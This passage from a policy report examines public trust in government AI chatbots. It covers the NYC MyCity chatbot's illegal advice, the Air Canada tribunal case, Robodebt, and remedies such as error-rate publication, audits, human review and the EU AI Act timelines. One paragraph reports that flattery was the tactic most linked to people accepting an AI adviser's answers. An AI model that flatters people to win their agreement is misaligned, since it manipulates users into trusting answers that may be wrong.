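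The mistake in these experiments was to compare the model with perfection instead of with the alternative. Someone who notices a free legal chatbot's error and goes back to asking a cousin may get worse advice. Publicising errors can therefore do harm, though that doesn't justify hiding them. The harm arises only if the chatbot is better than the cousin, and nobody can establish that without counting the chatbot's errors.

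Two later findings show limits to algorithm aversion. In 2018 the same researchers reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, on subjects from numerical estimates to romantic attraction. They called this algorithm appreciation. Logg's results are compatible with Dietvorst's because Logg's participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm fail.

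Conversation may make people more forgiving of an AI's errors. When Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones, participants accepted the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%, even though they learned the correct answers along the way. A good record also helped the AI more than it helped the humans. The models in Dietvorst's experiments only produced numbers, while a chatbot can explain, argue and flatter. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Overtrust therefore seems a more likely problem than aversion for public chatbots, at least until an error becomes news.

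### New York's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, launched a chatbot to help business owners understand city rules. It was part of MyCity, a project to bring city services together on one website. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages.

At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, said the chatbot had "garnered trust". He also mentioned an airline whose chatbot had misinformed a customer, and said government must not lose trust that way "even one time", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

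On 29 March, The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, and the local newsroom THE CITY published the results of their tests of the chatbot. According to its answers, employers could take a share of workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, all of which is generally illegal in New York. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage. The chatbot had been public for about five months by then. A business owner who believed these answers would have had little reason to complain, because they were in the owner's favor.

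Adams admitted that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot online (Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024)). He promised to fix it and predicted that people would come from elsewhere to study it. One of his advisers compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that had improved over time. The city's technology office said the chatbot had given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers" (Engadget's *NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024)).

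The first visible change was a stronger warning on the page, which now described the chatbot as a beta product and told people to check its answers against the links and not to use them as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes. The city later improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take, then extended it to general city services in March 2025.

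By the summer of 2025 the chatbot was still unreliable, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). When auditors asked how a business should dispose of its rubbish, the chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they asked again. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. The technology office said that generative AI is not always consistent and that it had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing.

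The auditors and the technology office also disagreed about how many users were dissatisfied. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 users rated a response. Fifty of the 70 ratings were negative, which the auditors reported as 71% dissatisfaction. The office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied.

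Neither percentage is a good estimate. Annoyed people may be more likely to leave a rating, so 71% could be too high. But 2.25% is close to the lowest figure possible, because it assumes that no one who stayed silent was unhappy. It also doesn't measure how many people were happy with a wrong answer. The office's accuracy figure had a similar problem. The office claimed more than 95%, but the auditors calculated between 84.8% and 92.7% for August when they divided by all the questions asked. The office's figure also left out answers that the office itself had marked as having room for improvement.

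The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said he would shut it down. He said it cost around half a million dollars and cited it as an example of waste in a budget with a $12 billion gap. A member of his transition team had read the original reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice saying that the beta test had ended.

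The errors ended the chatbot by giving a new mayor a reason to cut it, almost two years after reporters found them. People were still asking it more than a thousand questions a month in 2025, so it didn't close for lack of users. Even so, by July 2026 Mamdani's government had started to embrace AI, and he faced calls both to expand its use and to restrict it (City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026)). None of these accounts includes a survey of New Yorkers' trust before and after the scandal, so Kim's fear of losing that trust remains untested.

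### Who answers for a chatbot's mistake?

The airline that Kim mentioned was Air Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot wrote that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying their ticket. It linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 in total and applied in time, but got no refund. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but said it had linked to the correct page.

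Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that relying on the statement was reasonable and caused a loss.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also rejected the argument about the link because the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

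The reasoning about the link matters for public chatbots, because many of them, like MyCity, tell users to check each answer against the linked page. But the decision is a limited precedent. It did not come from a court, as Business Law Today notes. Rivers based the duty of care on the airline's commercial relationship with its customer, which users of a free government service don't have. He also had no contract terms to consider, because Air Canada never submitted them. A government whose chatbot makes users accept a disclaimer before they start, as MyCity eventually did, would have a stronger defence.

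Moffatt's case was also unusually easy to prove. The chatbot promised too much, so the error came to light when the airline refused to honor the promise. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and the loss was the difference between two fares. A parent who didn't claim a benefit because a chatbot gave a wrong answer would probably have no screenshot, and might not know there was anything to claim.

### When software makes the accusation

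The best-known failures of automation in government involved decisions rather than advice. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused 26,000 families of fraud, and the algorithm they used disproportionately targeted people with dual nationality or a migrant background, according to the OECD. Many families had to repay large sums they didn't owe. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised to compensate the victims.

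Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated welfare debts with simple arithmetic rather than AI. It took a person's income for the year from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Averaging would give them A$1,000 in every fortnight, so they would seem to have hidden income. The government then raised a debt and left the person to disprove it. It conceded in 2019 that debts based on averaging alone were unlawful, and later refunded them. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

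Victims of these systems easily noticed that something was wrong because they received letters demanding money, but they struggled to get officials to believe them over the software.

The scandals' effect on trust is hard to measure. The Dutch government fell during the pandemic, when trust in governments was changing for other reasons, and the victims may have lost much more trust than the public did. The OECD identified public resistance as a possible obstacle in almost half of the government uses of AI it reviewed, and linked some of the concern to earlier failures of automated decisions. People who distrust a childcare chatbot because of a benefits scandal are judging it by a very different kind of system. But the same government may run both, so what they learned from the scandal about its willingness to admit mistakes is still relevant.

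### Winning trust back

How an organisation should respond to an error may depend on whether people blame it on incompetence or dishonesty. In a 2004 study, Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks asked people to judge a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the applicant was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when the accusation was cheating. Apologies also worked better than denials when later evidence showed that the applicant was guilty.

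By this standard, Adams was right to admit that his chatbot had made mistakes, since the evidence was public and the failure looked like one of competence. But he also promised to fix it, and auditors were still getting inconsistent answers more than a year later. Air Canada admitted that the wording was misleading and offered a C$200 coupon, but then denied responsibility before the tribunal. In the Dutch and Australian cases, an apology for incompetence would not have been enough, because the victims also objected to how the state had treated them. Repair there consisted of refunds, compensation and official inquiries, which came years after people first complained.

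People may also be unable to tell honest errors from deliberate deception. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants rated the likelihood that the always-wrong assistant had made honest errors at 5.7 out of 7 on average, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. If an agency's chatbot wrongly tells people they can't claim a benefit, the agency may know it was an accident, but claimants who already suspect the government of trying to save money have little reason to assume so.

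## What would make trust in such a service deserved?

Users usually can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so their experience is a poor reason to trust a free AI service. They have a better reason if someone else looks for its errors, reports them honestly and repairs the damage. Most of the conditions below serve that purpose, and few need to delay a launch by much.

### Scope and refusals

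A chatbot should state which subjects it covers and decline questions outside them. Otherwise it may answer confidently without a good source, as GPT-5.5 did when it assumed a worker lived in California. Refusal can work when the chatbot searches a fixed set of pages, as in the Icelandic test by Einarsson and colleagues.

When a service refuses more questions, more people leave without an answer, but a refusal does less harm if it comes with the phone number of someone who can help.

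### Errors by topic and severity

A chatbot's average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a fifth of the questions people ask it are about tax, and it gets 70% of those right and 95% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which would mislead a pensioner with a tax question. Judging by LITRG's tests, GOV.UK Chat may have a milder version of this problem. Agencies should therefore publish error rates for each topic, with a separate count of errors that could harm someone's finances, legal rights or health.

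Estimating a 10% error rate to within 3 percentage points requires marking about 385 answers per topic (1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03²). Ten topics would need about 3,850, nearly three times as many as GDS reviewed in its app pilot. An agency could start with its riskiest topics.

Nobody seems to have tested whether such figures help ordinary users decide which answers to check. Advisers and the agency's managers may find them more useful, for example in deciding to switch off a topic until the answers improve.

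### Outside testing

People who built a service want it to do well, and so does a ministry that has bought it and publicly praised it. In New York, the technology office claimed higher accuracy for the MyCity chatbot than the city's auditors found. Self-tests can be candid, as when the Icelandic researchers reported serious problems with a service their own university runs, but outsiders can't easily tell which ones are.

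The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found "a surprising lack of evidence on the effectiveness and impact of AI tools", according to the OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI*. An audit office, a university or a charity like LITRG could supply some of that evidence by testing the tools. They would need money and access to the version people use, and would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

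### Human review

Review by a qualified person can catch errors that users would miss, but checking every answer would make a national service slow and expensive. It makes more sense to base the level of review on how much harm a wrong answer could do. An answer about library opening hours needs no review, but a lawyer should check a draft that tells a migrant whether to contact the immigration authorities. Citizens Advice's supervisors and Utah's staged checks on prescriptions are both attempts to find the right level of review.

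The British government's AI Playbook, its guidance for officials, emphasises human validation of high-risk decisions, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025). Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has a stricter rule. It won't use AI without a human intermediary where the public may deal directly with the AI or be significantly affected by it (APS AI Tracker's *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet*). But the department mainly advises ministers, so the rule restricts it much less than it would restrict a benefits office.

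Reviewers can also accept bad advice, as the health workers in Nigeria did. An agency can test its own reviewers by slipping drafts with known errors into their queue and counting how many they catch.

### A person to turn to

Some problems need a person who can open the case file, and chatbot users in Atlanta and Britain asked to reach a human. A good handover includes the conversation so far, so that users don't have to explain everything twice.

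People who can't or won't use a chatbot also need a way to get help without AI. The OECD recommends keeping non-digital and human-supported channels for anyone who prefers them. These channels also give users somewhere to go if the AI service closes, as Babylon's did in Rwanda.

Both conditions require staff, whose salaries a finance ministry may have hoped to save. The same staff may have time for the hard questions if the chatbot handles enough of the easy ones. But if the ministry cuts staff first, people the chatbot refers to them will just wait longer.

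### Complaint, correction and compensation

Jake Moffatt won his case against Air Canada partly because he had kept a screenshot. A public chatbot could give every user a dated copy of their conversation at almost no cost. If a parent missed a childcare deadline because of a wrong answer, the agency could backdate the claim to the day the parent asked.

Compensation may also cost less than agencies fear. Suppose that 10% of 100,000 answers are wrong, that one wrong answer in 50 causes a loss, and that the average loss is £300. Full compensation would cost £60,000, or 60p per answer. The bill could be much larger for a service that advises on tax or immigration, but its users already bear that risk.

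Compensation only helps people who discover the error. When an agency finds a faulty answer, it should also contact those who received it, which means keeping some record of who they are.

### Limits on personal data

Keeping that record makes it harder to protect privacy. An agency could let people choose whether to leave an address for corrections, and delete anything else that identifies them. It should also forbid suppliers from training models on the conversations, as Estonia did for its schools.

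Without such limits, people may hold back facts needed for a good answer. In a 2024 survey cited by the OECD, 37% of people said they did not trust their government with data collected through digital tools and AI, and 32% said they did. Focus groups for Ipsos' *National Data Library Report* (2026), on a planned British data service, wanted to know who could access what data and for what purposes. Privacy International worries in *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* that AI suppliers will turn public services into "private black boxes".

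Better data protection probably won't change public opinion much by itself. In the OECD's analysis, which asked about six results, people who expected agencies to use their data only for legitimate purposes were confident of 0.25 more results, while people who expected good regulation of new technology were confident of 0.75 more. Deleting conversations quickly also lowers the service's quality, because the team has fewer to check.

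### The OECD's framework

The OECD sorts measures like these into three groups:

- Enablers are what a government needs to use AI at all, namely governance, data, digital infrastructure, skills, investment, procurement and partnerships.
- Guardrails are rules, guidance, transparency, risk management and oversight.
- Engagement means involving the public, civil servants and other countries.

Most of the conditions above are safeguards, but they depend on resources such as skilled staff and up-to-date information. An agency can't publish error rates without people who know how to measure them, and New Zealand's pilot struggled because the web pages it relied on were out of date.

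The framework is a list of policy options, so a government can follow it and still release a poor chatbot. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* recommends a proportionate approach, rather than every guardrail for every use, "to avoid risk aversion and inaction". This is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decision, how much protection is enough, to the government that wants to launch the service.

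### Britain's public register

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which the British government introduced in November 2021, is a scheme under which public bodies publish records of their algorithmic tools, including what each tool is for and how it affects decisions. *Designing transparency for government AI* describes the kind of failure it was meant to prevent, such as the 2020 algorithm that estimated pupils' exam grades and favoured private schools. The register includes tools that deal directly with the public, such as a Foreign Office service that suggests guidance to British nationals abroad, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

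Departments were slow to comply. In February 2024 the government announced that it would make records mandatory. Computer Weekly reported that in March the register held seven records, and that only eight of the 32 organisations that answered a National Audit Office survey said they always or usually complied. A year later the register held only 33 records, and a parliamentary committee complained that too few departments were reporting (The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*).

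Publication then improved. By the end of 2025, departments had published records for every tool they had identified as in scope by March 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. There were 125 records by spring 2026.

This is real progress, but not full compliance. The target excluded any tool identified after March 2025, as well as arm's-length bodies, the semi-independent agencies that run many public services. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate for tools in use now, because no central list exists. A minister confirmed in February 2026 that the government has no single mechanism for counting all its AI tools (Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026)).

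The requirement is also a policy rather than a law. The government enforces it mainly through spending controls, so a team asking for money for a tool must first commit to publishing a record. A chatbot that a company supplied for free might never go through that check.

GDS evaluated in March 2026 whether the records increase public understanding and trust, but its progress page doesn't give the results.

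### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires little of ordinary chatbots. Their providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This helps people who would otherwise think they were talking to an official, but it doesn't help them judge the answers.

The Act is much stricter about "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Developers must manage risks, control the quality of their data and design the system so that people can oversee it. Public bodies must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, assign competent staff to oversee it, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation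 of the system's part in it.

A chatbot that only explains childcare rules would usually need only to give users the notice. If an authority used it to work out who qualifies, the stricter duties could apply.

Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending regulation came into force that postponed them (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). The dates are now:

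| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, including those that assess benefit claims | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms the first date, and the Council's statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the other two. The EU has therefore delayed protection by 16 months for the kind of system that did the most damage in the Netherlands, although data protection law already applies to such systems.

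California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers clinics and other health providers that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. They must tell patients that AI generated the message and how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. This exemption gives clinics a reason to check their messages. But the law doesn't cover someone who asks a general chatbot about a rash at home, and it sets no standard of accuracy.

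### Has public participation changed anything?

Nesta uses the term "social readiness" for whether the public finds an AI tool acceptable and on what conditions. In its deliberations on Magic Notes and Consult, people became fairly positive about tools with a limited task and a human in charge. That finding is useful to a council deciding whether to buy such a tool. But no published account seems to show that either tool was changed because of what participants said.

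Public views did feed into the ATRS. The government gathered them while designing the register, according to the Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes openness. In BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study for the government, participants wanted information that was easy to understand and available to people without an internet connection. The standard has a short summary for general readers and a longer technical part, but the register is a website, so the request for offline access went largely unmet.

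Ordinary user testing has had more visible effects on services. It led to the removal of AVA's condolences and to GDS's warnings about hallucination. These testers could improve a service, but nobody asked them whether it should exist. A government that wants to give the public real influence could promise to publish each recommendation with its own response, and say in advance what result would make it cancel the launch.

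### How strict should the rules be?

One argument for lighter rules is that delay harms people who now get no help. American legal aid groups turn away about half of the eligible people who seek their help. Each month that a sound chatbot is under review, some of these people miss deadlines it would have told them about. People rarely complain about a service that doesn't exist yet, so officials notice the harm from a bad launch far more easily than the harm from a late one. The OECD includes such delay in its list of risks of AI in government, calling it a "risk of inaction".

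Suppose a chatbot would help 1,000 people a month and harm 20, and delaying its launch by six months for review would halve the harm. Over the first year, review prevents 180 harms but leaves 6,000 people without help, so it is worth the delay only if the average harm is at least 33 times as bad as the average help is good. Over five years, review prevents 660 harms for the same 6,000 people left without help, and the ratio falls to about nine. Review is therefore easier to justify for a service that will last, provided that the improvement carries over to the next model.

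One argument for stricter rules is that the poorest users bear the most risk. People with money can ask a lawyer or doctor to check what a chatbot tells them, while the poorest users often act on it alone and have no savings to cover a mistake. If a government releases an untested service to them, they become its test subjects. A medical trial requires participants' consent and an ethics committee's approval, but users of a "beta" chatbot may get only a line of small print. A poor service could also permanently replace the human help they were entitled to.

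Open Rights Group also argues in *MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* that the public sector's adoption of AI is opaque and unaccountable. In September 2026 the group, supported by Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs, called on the British government to regulate it in line with human rights. If the group is right about the opacity, the claim that a chatbot is better than nothing is hard to accept, because nobody outside the government can check it.

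The argument for speed is strongest where a user can check the answer and undo a mistake, as with finding a form or preparing questions for a doctor. It is weak for deportation, eviction and medical emergencies, where one error can do permanent harm. In those cases, a government could still start quickly by giving the tool to advisers first, as Citizens Advice did. The advisers' clients would get help sooner without having to judge the AI's answers.
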